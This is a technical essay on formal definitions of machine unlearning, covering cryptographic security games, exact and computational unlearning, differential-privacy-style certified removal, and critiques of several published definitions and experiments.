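# Formal definitions of machine unlearning drawn from cryptography

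## What has to be defined, and the tools cryptography offers

Machine unlearning changes a trained machine-learning model to remove some of what it learned from its training data. Developers use it when a person exercises a legal right to erasure, when a copyright owner objects to the use of a work, or when a dataset turns out to contain material that should not be there. Even after the files are deleted, the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, still depend on them. Retraining without the unwanted data would remove this dependence, but retraining a large model for every request is too expensive. In *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026) trace the field to a 2015 paper by Cao and Yang, which posed the problem of achieving the effect of retraining with less computation.

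We need to define what it means for an unlearning method to work before we can check whether one that uses less computation than retraining does. Cryptographers had the same problem with encryption. They agreed that a ciphertext, the scrambled form of a message, should reveal nothing about the message, but they had to develop many formal tools to turn that requirement into a statement they could prove or refute. Unlearning researchers have since borrowed many of these tools.

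### Training, deletion and retraining

Let D be the training dataset. The forget set F is the part of D whose influence the developer wants to remove, and the retain set R is the rest. An unlearning algorithm takes F and the model trained on D, and outputs the unlearned model. The retrained model is the result of running the training procedure, Train, from scratch on R alone. Because F is not used in its training, the retrained model carries no influence of F, and it has therefore become what *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) calls the "de facto gold standard".

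A neural network starts training from random parameters and usually processes its examples in random order, so two runs on the same data give different models. Train(R) is therefore a probability distribution over models rather than a single model, and a definition of unlearning has to compare distributions. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, call unlearning exact when, for every D and every F, the unlearned model has the same distribution as Train(R).

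A simple example shows why the whole distribution matters. Suppose Train(R) returns model A or model B with equal probability, and an unlearning algorithm returns A whenever the forget set held Alice's record and B whenever it held Bob's. Retraining could have produced either model, but the algorithm's output reveals whose record the developer removed.

Exact unlearning is easy for some kinds of model. A k-nearest-neighbours classifier stores its training examples and labels a new input by finding the most similar ones. Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* that deleting the forget set leaves exactly the examples that training on R would have stored. A neural network has no separate entries to delete, because training on each example adjusts parameters shared by all of them.

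### Why a missing answer is not a definition

Judging unlearning by whether the model still answers questions about the forget set confuses silence with ignorance and absence of influence. A model is silent if it does not output the answers to the questions the tester happened to ask. It is ignorant if no method of extracting the answers succeeds. Absence of influence, the condition discussed in the last few paragraphs, means that the model has the distribution it would have had without F.

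A developer can easily train a model to reply "I don't know" to a class of questions without removing the underlying information. Yoon and colleagues collect findings in which supposedly forgotten content came back after a paraphrase, a switch of language, a little further training, or storing the parameters at lower precision.

A model free of the forget set's influence can still answer questions about that set. If a deleted article reports a fact that also appears in the retain set, a model retrained without the article will still state the fact. Even without such a duplicate, it may guess part of the answer correctly. It then scores above zero on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer, while a blanket refusal pushes the score towards zero. A benchmark that treats lower scores as better would therefore rank the refusal above retraining.

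A model that can no longer produce particular answers may still be influenced by them. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model trained on unauthorised worked solutions to mathematics problems. The model might lose every one of those solutions and still reason better than it would have without them. The retraining standard allows it to keep that skill only if the retrained model has it too. A freshly initialised network would not meet the standard either, because it contains nothing from the forget set but also lacks everything a model would learn from R.

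They therefore conclude that the word "unlearning" should cover only cases with a precise forget set and a retrained model as the baseline. One can accept the distinction without restricting the word in this way. A developer who wants to remove a dangerous skill gains nothing by matching a retrained model that still has it, and needs another measure of success.

### Two encrypted messages

Cryptographers' basic tool is the security game, a fixed procedure between an attacker and a "challenger" who runs the system under test. In the game for encryption, the attacker picks two messages of equal length, say "sell" and "hold". The challenger draws a secret key, flips a coin to get a hidden bit b, encrypts "sell" if b is 0 and "hold" if b is 1, and gives the attacker the ciphertext. The attacker then guesses b. Blind guessing wins half the time, and the attacker's advantage is the amount by which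 its probability of winning exceeds one half.

The smallest example uses messages of one bit. The challenger draws a key bit k and sends the message unchanged if k is 0, flipped if k is 1. If the key is fair, the ciphertext is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the message was, so every strategy has advantage zero. If the key is instead 0 with probability 0.6, an attacker who assumes the ciphertext is the message is right 60% of the time, an advantage of 0.1 over guessing. Cryptographers also measure advantage as the difference between the probability that the attacker answers 1 when the message is 1 (here 0.6) and when it is 0 (here 0.4), which comes to 0.2. Boneh and Shoup (2017), in *A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography*, prove that this difference is always twice the excess over guessing. Papers on unlearning use both scales, so a reader comparing their figures needs to check which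 one each paper uses.

Different games can have different target probabilities. In the general pattern Shoup (2004) describes, the probability of some event must be very close to the target for every efficient attacker. The target may be 0, 1/2 or the probability of an event in another game. In *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026), the challenger draws one of three cases with equal probability, so blind guessing succeeds a third of the time.

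The game can be adapted to unlearning by replacing the two messages with two models, one unlearned and one retrained, and asking the attacker which is which. It can also use a single unlearned model and ask about examples. In *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, Tu, Hu and Ma (2024) have the attacker judge whether examples come from the forget set or from data the model never saw. This is a form of membership inference, which means guessing from a model whether a given example was in its training data. They average over all the ways of splitting the data so that quirks of particular examples cancel and the retrained model gets an advantage of exactly zero, a fixed reference point that raw attack scores lack.

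Cryptographers require an adversary's advantage to be negligible as a function of a security parameter n, an adjustable quantity such as the length of the key. A function f(n) is negligible if for every c > 0 there is some n₀ such that |f(n)| < 1/nᶜ for all n ≥ n₀. This means that it eventually shrinks faster than the inverse of any polynomial. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible, but 1/n¹⁰⁰ is not. Because negligibility describes how the advantage behaves across a sequence of systems as n grows, no measurement on one trained model can establish it or, strictly, refute it.

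### Measuring the gap between two distributions

An attacker in such a game tries to tell two distributions apart. Two random outputs are statistically close, within δ, if the probability of any event differs by at most δ between them. This bound holds even against an attacker with unlimited computing power. Computational indistinguishability is weaker, requiring only that every polynomial-time attacker has a negligible advantage.

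The two conditions can differ greatly. A pseudorandom generator stretches a random seed of, say, 128 bits into a string of a million bits, so it can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. Someone able to try every seed could almost always tell a generated string from a truly random one, but if the generator is good, no one with real computers can. Likewise, a computational definition of unlearning would accept model parameters that still encode the forget set, provided no feasible calculation could tell them from retrained ones.

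A third measure comes from differential privacy, a standard for publishing statistics under which no single person's record may change the distribution of the output by much. Vadhan (2017), in *The Complexity of Differential Privacy*, calls X and Y (ε, δ)-indistinguishable if, for every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[X ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Y ∈ S] + δ  and  Pr[Y ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[X ∈ S] + δ.

In unlearning, X is typically the unlearned model and Y the retrained one, and *The Unseen Threat* (2026) notes that setting both ε and δ to zero gives exact unlearning. If ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, a feature found in 20% of retrained models must appear in 18.1% to 22.1% of unlearned models. An attacker who sees one model, equally likely to be of either kind, can guess its origin correctly at most 52.5% of the time. Raising ε to 1 raises that limit to 73.1%. Vadhan treats ε as small but not negligible, with 0.1 as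 a typical value, so this type of guarantee allows an attacker an advantage that would count as a break in a cryptographic game.

The δ bounds the chance that the ε guarantee fails altogether, and Vadhan requires it to be negligible. A mechanism that publishes one randomly chosen row of a dataset half the time shows why. With 1,000 rows, changing one person's row shifts the probability of any event by at most 0.0005. This statistical distance is very small, but the mechanism still exposes somebody completely half the time. It fails the ε guarantee because a row that is absent from one dataset has probability zero there, and multiplying zero by e^ε cannot give 0.0005.

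Differential privacy cannot simply require a smaller statistical distance, because a mechanism whose output barely depends on any single row also barely depends on the whole dataset, which makes it useless. Deletion is easier in this respect. Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020), in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, observe that the system may depend on the data without limit before a deletion request, so a bound on statistical distance that applies only after the request still allows useful systems.

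### Real and ideal worlds

Games suit a yes-or-no secret. The broader claim that an attacker "learns nothing" is harder to define because the attacker may already know a lot, for instance that the message is in English. *How To Simulate It* (Lindell, 2017) explains how to solve this by comparing the real world, in which the attacker receives the ciphertext, with an ideal world, in which the attacker doesn't. If an attacker in the ideal world can output the same information with almost the same probability, the real attacker learned nothing from the ciphertext.

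The proof of such a claim uses a simulator, an algorithm that must reproduce what was seen in the real world without access to the protected data. For encryption, the simulator generates its own key, encrypts a string of zeros as long as the real message, runs the attacker on the ciphertext and returns the attacker's output. If this output differed noticeably from the attacker's output in the real world, the attacker could distinguish an encryption of zeros from an encryption of the message, which would mean the cipher was not secure.

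The simulator needs the message's length to do this, so a cipher that reveals length passes the test. Whoever writes a definition decides what may leak by choosing what to give the simulator. For deletion, the counterpart of the ideal world is a reference world, an imagined situation without the deleted data. Garg and colleagues use a world in which the user never sent the data. Other choices lead to different definitions.

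### What fixes an attacker model

An attacker model has to specify what the attacker can see and do, because none of these tools does. For unlearning, this means answering six questions.

- Does the attacker see the parameters (white-box access), or only send inputs and read outputs (black-box access)? An (ε, δ) bound on the parameters carries over to anything computed from them, including the outputs. The reverse fails. Some definitions go beyond the model and expose the operator's whole memory, where, as Garg and colleagues note, the gap left by an erased file can reveal its size.
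- Does the attacker see one release or a series of them?
- Does the attacker see the model from before the deletion as well? *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) assumes not, on the ground that an operator would take the old model offline at once. Brimhall and colleagues hand it to the attacker.
- Who chooses the data and the deletion requests? In the game of Brimhall and colleagues the attacker chooses both, because in life it is users who decide what to have deleted. In *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* the challenger picks the forget set. A request chosen after seeing earlier models or outputs is an adaptive request.
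- What does the attacker know from elsewhere? Differential privacy allows for any side knowledge whatever, while *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* separates attackers who hold a few samples resembling the training data from attackers who hold none.
- How much computing can the attacker do? The usual answers are "any amount" and "polynomial time".

Brimhall and colleagues justify assuming a very strong attacker by pointing out that a method which withstands it also withstands every weaker one. This is true, but it applies only to methods that pass. A method that fails against an attacker with the old model and the full training set may still be safe against someone who can only chat with the model.

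### A published sum

A very small service shows how much depends on these answers. Alice, Bob and Carol submit the numbers 7, 4 and 12, and the service publishes the sum, 23. Here "training" is addition and the "model" is the total. When Alice asks for deletion, the service subtracts 7 and publishes 16.

Retraining would mean adding 4 and 12 again, which also gives 16. Neither calculation involves randomness, so the unlearned and retrained outputs are identical (ε = δ = 0), and even an attacker with unlimited computing power has no advantage in telling them apart. Cohen and colleagues use exact sums to show what unlearning was meant to achieve, since one subtraction replaces adding up all the remaining numbers again.

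They also use the example to show how deletion can reveal the deleted number. Anyone who has seen both totals can recover Alice's number by computing 23 − 16 = 7, which they call a differencing attack. The perfect score still holds because the retraining comparison sets 16 against 16 and never uses the 23. A simulator that holds only Bob's and Carol's numbers can produce the second total but not the pair (23, 16), since the 23 depends on Alice's number.

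Whether deletion protects Alice depends on what the attacker has seen and already knows. An attacker who sees only the 16 learns nothing about Alice's number. Someone who already knew Bob's and Carol's numbers could work out the 7 as soon as the first total appeared, and no later deletion can undo that. The service could make the subtraction less exact by adding noise to the second total, but then it would no longer be publishing what retraining gives.

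## Indistinguishability from a retrained model

Subtracting Alice's 7 gave exactly the total that retraining would have given. When training involves chance, unlearning and retraining each produce a distribution over models, and the earliest definition of unlearning did not yet require these distributions to be equal.

### Exact unlearning as equality of distributions

*Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (Cao and Yang, 2015) calls unlearning complete when the unlearned system gives the same prediction as the retrained system for every possible input. Cao and Yang achieved this for learning algorithms that use the training data only through sums. One example is a naive Bayes spam filter, which stores only counts. If six of the ten spam emails in the training data contain the word "prize", the filter estimates the probability of "prize" in spam as 6/10. To delete one of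 those six emails, the operator lowers both counts by one. The estimate becomes 5/9, the same as a fresh count of the remaining nine emails would give. With Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, this approach cut the time to forget one sample from over a day to less than a second.

Randomised training complicates the definition because retraining can produce many different systems. Cao and Yang therefore accepted an unlearned system that agrees with any one of them, which is too weak because it ignores how likely each system is. Suppose retraining gives model A 99% of the time and model B 1% of the time, while the unlearning algorithm always returns B. The algorithm meets their definition, but someone who sees B, and who initially thought retraining and unlearning equally likely, should now be 99% sure that the developer used the unlearning algorithm. Their argument about k-means, which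 groups data points around k centres, has the same gap. They resume the old computation without the deleted point and observe that a fresh run could have started from the same state, but a fresh run might rarely start there.

Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019), in *Making AI Forget You*, closed the gap by requiring equal distributions. In their definition, an operation deletes record i exactly if, for every dataset D and every i,

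Unlearn(D, Train(D), i) =ᵈ Train(D without record i),

where =ᵈ means that every set of models has the same probability on both sides. They assume that whoever picks i does so without looking at the trained model.

Requiring equal weights is different from requiring equal distributions, and it makes no sense when training is randomised. Two retraining runs on the same retain set end with different weights, so even retraining would fail the test. The two requirements coincide only if training is deterministic. Recent papers still conflate them. Prenkaj, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Routing for Unlearning*, define exact unlearning by the parameters of "the" retrained model, as if there were only one. They then call their unlearned language model indistinguishable from it because a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two samples of scores, gave p > 0.05. That result shows only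 that one statistic failed to separate the models at one sample size, whereas no statistic could separate models with equal distributions at any sample size.

Exact unlearning can take little computation even when training is random. Ginart and colleagues built a version of k-means that randomly assigns the data points to separate groups, finds centres within each group, and then clusters those centres to get the final ones. To delete a point, the operator recomputes only the centres of its group and the final clustering. The other groups can stay as they are because randomly reassigning the remaining points would give the same distribution of groups. On six datasets, training once and then deleting 1,000 points one at a time was 13 to 71 times faster than retraining after each deletion.

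They compare their definition to perfect secrecy, the property of the one-bit cipher with a fair key. But exact deletion doesn't guarantee that the data stays private. As they point out, an algorithm that publishes its whole dataset supports exact deletion, since the operator can publish the dataset again without the deleted record.

### Close parameters and close outputs

Models with different parameters can give the same outputs. For example, a network that computes b · max(0, a·x), with positive parameters a and b, computes 6 · max(0, x) whether (a, b) is (3, 2) or (6, 1), so no query can distinguish the two settings. A developer could use the choice between them to record whether the forget set contained Alice's data. Only someone with white-box access could read this record, since black-box access reveals only the outputs.

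Parameters can also be close while outputs are far apart. A classifier that answers "yes" when w·x is positive reverses its answer on every nonzero input if w moves from 0.001 to −0.001. Parameters that are close can still be perfectly distinguishable. If retraining always gives 16 and unlearning always gives 16.000001, anyone who can read the last digit can tell them apart. In *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024) therefore bound the distance between their estimate and the retrained parameters, then add enough random noise to make a gap of that size hard to detect.

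Some definitions compare only the outputs of the unlearned and retrained models. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) averages the squared distance between the two models' predictions over m test inputs and requires the average to be at most some ε. This compares two particular models rather than two distributions, and the average can hide a single failure. If the models agree on 9,999 inputs and differ by 1 on the last, the average is 0.0001, even if the last input is the forgotten record.

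Yu and colleagues show that a common type of unlearning, which uses only gradients computed on the forget set, cannot reliably meet even this requirement. These gradients indicate how to change the parameters to make the model perform worse on the forget set. They consider two linear regression models with more parameters than data points, trained on the same two datasets in opposite orders. Each unlearning step multiplies the difference between the models along the directions of the forget examples by a factor greater than one. If the factor is 1.2, a difference of 0.1 grows to 3.8 in twenty steps. The two models therefore cannot both end up near the same retrained model.

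The method still fails if the operator retrains in the original order, so that each history has its own retrained model, although this changes the number of steps in the result. The two retrained models stay a fixed distance apart while the distance between the unlearned models grows without limit, so at least one unlearned model must eventually end up far from the retrained model it should match.

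In practice, developers stop unlearning early. Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned language models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on four datasets in four different orders, then ran a single pass of unlearning on one dataset. The loss of accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, varied by more than 20% between orders. They compared these models only with one another, so the experiment shows that the order matters but doesn't measure how far any model was from a retrained one.

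### The computational unlearning game

Brimhall and colleagues define computational unlearning through a security game in which an adversary tries to distinguish an unlearned model from a retrained one. A method meets the definition if the adversary cannot reliably tell them apart. The white-box version of the game has seven steps.

1. The challenger describes the training and unlearning algorithms to the attacker.
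2. The attacker chooses the dataset D.
3. The challenger trains the original model on D and gives it to the attacker, parameters included.
4. The attacker chooses the forget set F from D.
5. The challenger runs the unlearning algorithm on the original model and F. Separately, it trains a new model from scratch on the retain set.
6. The challenger flips a coin to decide the order and hands the attacker both the unlearned and the retrained model.
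7. The attacker guesses which is which.

The method passes if every polynomial-time attacker guesses correctly with probability below 1/2 + negl(λ), where negl is a negligible function and λ is the security parameter.

The black-box game changes only step 6. The attacker can send inputs to the two models and read their answers, but cannot see their parameters. It still has the original model's parameters, which an ordinary chatbot user would not have. This gives the attacker much more access than the game in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025), where the attacker sees the output of a single model and never has any model's parameters.

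The original model is the attacker's most useful information. Exact unlearning compares only the unlearned and retrained models with each other, but in the game they must also be indistinguishable when the attacker compares each with the original. The challenger trains the retrained model from scratch with fresh randomness, so it shares no random choices with the original. The unlearned model must therefore show no detectable sign of sharing any either, which is hard to achieve for a method that saves computation by starting from the original's parameters.

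### Conditions on usefulness and cost

Brimhall and colleagues add two conditions to exclude trivial solutions. The trivial solution they have in mind is an unlearning algorithm that discards the model and returns a freshly initialised network. If training works, this algorithm fails the game even without these conditions, because the attacker can tell the two models apart by their accuracy. It passes only if training also returns an untrained network whatever the data.

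The usefulness condition therefore has to require that training achieves something. The paper defines "meaningful" utility as performing better than an untrained network, but its printed condition only requires the original and retrained models to have nearly equal utility. An idle training algorithm satisfies that condition because both of its models are equally useless. Requiring both models to have meaningful utility would exclude it. The unlearned model would then need no condition of its own, because the attacker could use any noticeable gap in accuracy to distinguish it from the retrained model.

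The definition needs a limit on computation because retraining from scratch would otherwise satisfy it perfectly. If the unlearning algorithm ignores the original model and retrains on the retain set, the challenger gives the attacker two independent draws from the same distribution, and the attacker can only guess. Unlearning must therefore take less computation than retraining. The printed inequality is reversed and requires retraining to take less computation than unlearning, which would exclude every useful method.

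### Nearest-neighbour models pass

The k-nearest-neighbours classifier meets the definition exactly. Suppose D holds three labelled points, (1, red), (2, red) and (9, blue), and the attacker asks to forget (2, red). Deleting that entry leaves (1, red) and (9, blue), the same two points that training on the retain set stores. The challenger gives the attacker two identical models, so their order reveals nothing about the coin flip, and the attacker wins with probability 1/2.

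This works for any D and F, even against an attacker with unlimited computing power, as long as the software stores the list in the same form after a deletion as after training. An empty slot left by the deleted entry would let the attacker tell the two models apart. The naive Bayes filter also passes, because its adjusted counts equal those from retraining.

### Deterministic unlearning fails when training is random

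Many proposed methods update a neural network without making any random choices. Brimhall and colleagues prove that no such method can pass the game if training is random.

The attacker has the original model, the forget set and a description of the unlearning algorithm, so it runs the algorithm itself. Because the algorithm is deterministic, this produces exactly the unlearned model the challenger holds. The attacker then compares this model with the two it is offered. If only one matches, the attacker identifies that one as the unlearned model. If both match, it guesses at random.

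Let p be the largest probability with which training on the retain set returns any single model, and let q be the probability that it returns the particular model the attacker computed. Then q is at most p, and

Pr[attacker wins] = (1 − q) · 1 + q · ½ = 1 − q/2 ≥ 1 − p/2.

If retraining is equally likely to give either of two models, the attacker wins 75% of the time. For a neural network trained from random weights, p is practically zero and the attacker almost always wins. To keep the attacker's success probability below 1/2 + negl(λ), p would have to be within a negligible distance of 1, so training would have to be practically deterministic.

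The published proof is slightly looser because it leaves out the coin toss and uses the bound 1 − p, which contradicts the definition only when p is below one half. The paper also defines random training by Shannon entropy, the average unpredictability of the result, but its proof uses min-entropy, which depends only on p. Suppose training returns one model 90% of the time and otherwise picks evenly among 64 others. Its Shannon entropy is about 1.07 bits, enough to meet the paper's definition of random training, but 1 − p is only 0.1, so the proof reaches no contradiction. The count above, which includes the coin toss, gives the attacker at least a 55% chance of success.

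The theorem also holds for Shannon entropy in general. An efficient training algorithm can only output models of polynomial length, so if all but a negligible part of the probability fell on one model, the rest could contribute almost no entropy, and the total could not stay above one bit.

In the black-box game, this proof needs an extra step. The attacker can compute the unlearned model but must recognise it from its outputs, and networks with different parameters may give the same output for every input, as (3, 2) and (6, 1) did. The attacker therefore has to find an input on which the two candidates differ. This is usually easy for networks trained from different random starts, but random parameters alone don't guarantee it.

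When training is deterministic, the attacker can compute the retrained model and look for that instead. The same count shows that the unlearned model must equal the retrained one except with negligible probability. Brimhall and colleagues call this kind of exact agreement perfect unlearning, and both the nearest-neighbour classifier and the published sum achieve it.

### What the original model contributes

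The impossibility result depends on the attacker having the original model. For example, a training algorithm could ignore its data and return model A or model B with equal probability, and the unlearning algorithm could return the original model unchanged. This unlearning algorithm is deterministic and meets the definition of exact unlearning, since the unlearned and retrained models are each equally likely to be A or B. Yet an attacker who holds the original wins the game 75% of the time by picking the model that matches it, even though the models contain no information about the training data.

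The same thing happens with a useful algorithm, the grouped version of k-means. After a deletion, every group except one keeps its old centres, whereas retraining assigns the points to new groups and almost always finds different centres. An attacker who sees the stored group centres before and after the deletion can therefore recognise the unlearned model, even though the method satisfies Ginart and colleagues' definition. This is possible because the method saves time by reusing the results of earlier random choices.

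Whether an attacker has the original model depends on how the developer released it. Anyone who downloaded an open-weight model can keep the original, but if users only had access through a company's servers, the original parameters may never have left the company. Brimhall and colleagues accept that certified removal, which places an (ε, δ) bound on the difference between the unlearned and retrained models, could be a viable alternative if the attacker lacks the original and the bound is tight enough. They also suggest allowing the attacker a bounded advantage that is larger than negligible.

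### Experiments on image classifiers

Brimhall and colleagues played the game against four published methods. They used ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, and CIFAR-10, a dataset with 50,000 training images in ten classes. Three of the methods have no formal guarantee:

- Bad-teacher unlearning trains the model to imitate a randomly initialised network on the forget set.
- Amnesiac unlearning tries to reverse the training updates from every batch that contained a forgotten example.
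- Selective synaptic dampening shrinks the weights that seem to matter most for the forget set.

The remaining method, certified deep unlearning by Zhang and colleagues, estimates the retrained parameters and comes with an (ε, δ) certificate.

The attacker used two scores to tell unlearned models from retrained ones. The first comes from membership inference. Methods designed to make forgotten examples look like non-members often overshoot, so the model with the suspiciously low score is usually the unlearned one. The second measures how far a model's predictions have moved from the original model's. The attacker adds a little noise to each image in the forget set, gives it to the original model and a candidate, and computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions. Unlearned models tended to stay much closer to the original than retrained ones did.

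Each setting had 128 trials with randomly chosen forget sets. The attacker's success rate generally rose with the size of the forget set and exceeded 60% at every size. When the forget set was a whole class of 5,000 images, the attacker identified the unlearned model every time with either score.

A result of 60% in 128 trials has a 95% interval of roughly 51% to 69%, so the weakest results show an advantage over guessing but not how large it is. The decision rule also varied. For selective synaptic dampening, the lower membership score indicated the unlearned model only when the forget set had 30 or fewer examples. An attacker who knows the algorithms can legitimately learn such a rule from practice runs. Even if the researchers had chosen the better direction after seeing the results, pure guessing would have succeeded only about 53.5% of the time on average, so this choice cannot explain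 the findings.

For certified deep unlearning, Brimhall and colleagues fixed the forget set at 1,000 images and tried five noise levels, from σ = 0.00001 to σ = 0.1 in powers of ten. The divergence score identified the unlearned model in every trial, but how it did so seems to have changed with the noise. The unlearned model's divergence from the original rose with σ and crossed that of the retrained model somewhere between 0.001 and 0.01. Below the crossing, the attacker could recognise the unlearned model because it was closer to the original than the retrained model was, and above the crossing because it was further away. They note that the two models would be harder to separate by this score near the crossing, where they did not test.

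### Is certified deep unlearning deterministic?

Zhang and colleagues define the unlearned parameters as w̃ + Y, where w̃ is an estimate of the retrained parameters and Y is Gaussian noise, added during unlearning, with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. An attacker who reruns the algorithm gets different noise and therefore a different model, so the impossibility theorem doesn't apply. Brimhall and colleagues nevertheless list this method among those that are "not randomized" and conclude that it can never achieve computational unlearning. Their own experiment contradicts this, because the σ in it is the size of the random noise. "Not randomized" does describe deletion in older certified methods, which add randomness during training and then delete by a fixed calculation.

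The method's failure is therefore an experimental finding and doesn't refute the certificate, which is based on a different comparison. In Zhang and colleagues' definition, the reference model is trained on the retain set and then run through the unlearning algorithm with an empty forget set, which adds noise to it too. In the game, the challenger hands over the retrained model without noise, so an attacker may win by detecting the noise itself. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) uses the same kind of adjusted reference so that its definition can accommodate deterministic training.

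The certificate also requires enough noise: σ ≥ (Δ/ε) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)), where Δ bounds the distance between the estimate w̃ and the true retrained parameters. For ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, σ must be at least 9.7 times Δ. The largest noise level in the experiment, 0.1, would meet this requirement only if the estimate were within about 0.01 of the retrained parameters, with the distance taken over all the millions of weights together. If σ is small and the error bound is loose, a certificate can be formally valid but have an ε too large to restrict an attacker.

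Randomness is necessary but not sufficient for passing the game with a randomly trained model. Brimhall and colleagues show that adding noise only to a model's answers meets the definition but makes the model useless.

### Does being distinguishable mean leaking data?

The attacker in this game chooses the dataset and the forget set, so the only thing it doesn't know is the coin flip that determines which model came from which procedure. It wins by detecting how a model was produced, which may or may not involve the forgotten data.

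A method that passes this test protects forgotten records nearly as well as retraining does. Suppose a technique could recover a forgotten record from 30% of unlearned models but only 10% of retrained ones. The attacker could try it on both candidates, pick the one from which it recovered the record, and guess at random if it worked on both or neither. The attacker would then win with probability 1/2 + (0.3 − 0.1)/2 = 0.6. So if no efficient attacker can win noticeably more than half the time, no efficient technique can extract noticeably more from the unlearned model than from a retrained one. The test doesn't guard against leaks that retraining also allows. The nearest-neighbour classifier passes perfectly, but anyone who kept the original model can find the deleted examples by comparing its stored examples with those in the unlearned model.

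An algorithm can fail the game without leaking information about the deleted data. Chourasia and Shah (2023), in *Forget Unlearning*, consider an algorithm that answers every deletion request with one fixed, untrained model. The developer could have chosen this model before collecting any data, so it contains no information about D, including the forget set. The algorithm still fails exact unlearning, because retraining almost never produces that model, and it fails the game, because the attacker knows which model to look for. Chourasia and Shah call the existing definitions incomplete for rejecting a valid method of deletion.

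A small change to the example produces a useful model that the game still rejects, which answers the objection that rejecting a useless model is no loss. Suppose the developer's normal procedure trains for 50 passes over the data. For a deletion request, it trains from scratch on the retain set for 49 passes and then sets one unimportant weight to zero as a marker. This takes slightly less computation than retraining, and the resulting model is about as accurate and depends only on the retain set and fresh random choices. The attacker sees the marker and wins essentially every time.

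The same ambiguity affects the experiments. A model may stay close to the original on forgotten images because it still holds information about them, or simply because the two models share a random starting point and most of their training. Brimhall and colleagues' divergence score doesn't separate these explanations. One could separate them by running the unlearning algorithm on a model that never saw the forget set, then testing whether the attacker can distinguish the result from a freshly trained model. If it can, it is detecting the effects of the algorithm rather than traces of the data.

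Chourasia and Shah propose a definition in which the reference can be the output of any random procedure that does not use the deleted record, including procedures other than retraining. The unlearned model must be close to at least one such reference. They measure closeness by Rényi divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal. The fixed model passes with divergence zero, since it can serve as its own reference, and so does the marked model. Because the definition permits useless models, they require accuracy separately.

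A tester cannot search through every possible reference. For requests chosen in advance, the tester can instead train two models on datasets that differ only in the record to be deleted, delete that record from each, and compare the distributions of the two unlearned models over many runs. If both distributions are close to the same reference, they must also be close to each other. In the published-sum example, changing Alice's 7 to a 9 still leaves 16 after her record is deleted. The algorithm that returns model A for Alice's record and model B for Bob's fails this check, although retraining could have produced either model.

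## Bounds in the style of differential privacy

Few unlearning methods for neural networks can reproduce the retrained distribution exactly. Most methods with a proof instead allow a limited difference, measured with the ε and δ of differential privacy.

### From differential privacy to certified removal

A training algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if Train(D) and Train(D′) are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, kept this inequality but applied it to a different pair of distributions. An unlearning algorithm achieves (ε, δ)-certified removal if, for every dataset D, every record x in D and every set S of models,

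Pr[Unlearn(Train(D), D, x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Train(D without x) ∈ S] + δ,

and the same holds with the two probabilities exchanged.

Differential privacy protects everyone in the dataset, starting with the first release, whereas certified removal protects only the people who ask for deletion, and only in the model released afterwards. Certified removal puts no limit on what the original model, Train(D), reveals.

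Suppose a clinic publishes the number of its patients who have a certain disease. Publishing the exact number gives no differential privacy. The clinic can still delete a patient with the disease by subtracting one. This gives the same number as a recount, so certified removal holds with ε = 0. To make the number differentially private, the clinic could add noise from a Laplace distribution of scale 10, whose density falls by a factor of e^0.1 with each unit of distance from its centre. One patient changes the count by at most one, so the noisy count has ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.

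Guo and colleagues give the nearest-neighbour classifier as another model that is not private but allows perfect deletion. They place certified removal between retraining, which needs the most computation, and differential privacy, which needs no work at deletion but usually makes the model less accurate.

### What each variant takes as its reference

Certified removal compares the unlearned model with the retrained model itself. If training is deterministic, retraining can produce only one model, and adding noise during unlearning would make the output differ from it. The operator therefore has to randomise training, which lowers accuracy somewhat even if nobody requests a deletion.

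*Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2020) separates the model the operator keeps from the one it publishes. The operator handles a sequence of additions and deletions, and adds noise to each model before publishing it. After each update, the published model must be (ε, δ)-indistinguishable from the one the operator would have published after retraining on the current dataset R. The reference is thus Publish(Train(R)), where Publish adds the noise.

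The operator may keep the noise-free model secret and start the next update from it. The bound doesn't cover this secret model, so someone who breaks into the server could learn more than the bound allows. Neel and colleagues call an algorithm "perfect" if it saves only the published model and starts the next update from that. Brimhall and colleagues instead use "perfect unlearning" to mean exact agreement with retraining.

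Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021), in *Remember What You Want to Forget*, use the unlearning algorithm in the reference as well. They compare

Unlearn(F, Train(D), T(D)) with Unlearn(∅, Train(R), T(R)),

where ∅ is an empty deletion request and T is a summary of the data that the operator stores during training. Because the unlearning algorithm adds noise on both sides, training can remain deterministic, and the original model loses no accuracy. The stored summary is outside the bound, just like the secret model of Neel and colleagues. If the operator computed it from the deleted records, it has to correct or erase it separately.

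The fixed untrained model and the marked 49-pass model fail the comparison with retraining, but both pass under this reference with ε = δ = 0, provided the algorithm treats an empty request in the same way. This definition therefore needs a separate condition on accuracy, as Chourasia and Shah's does.

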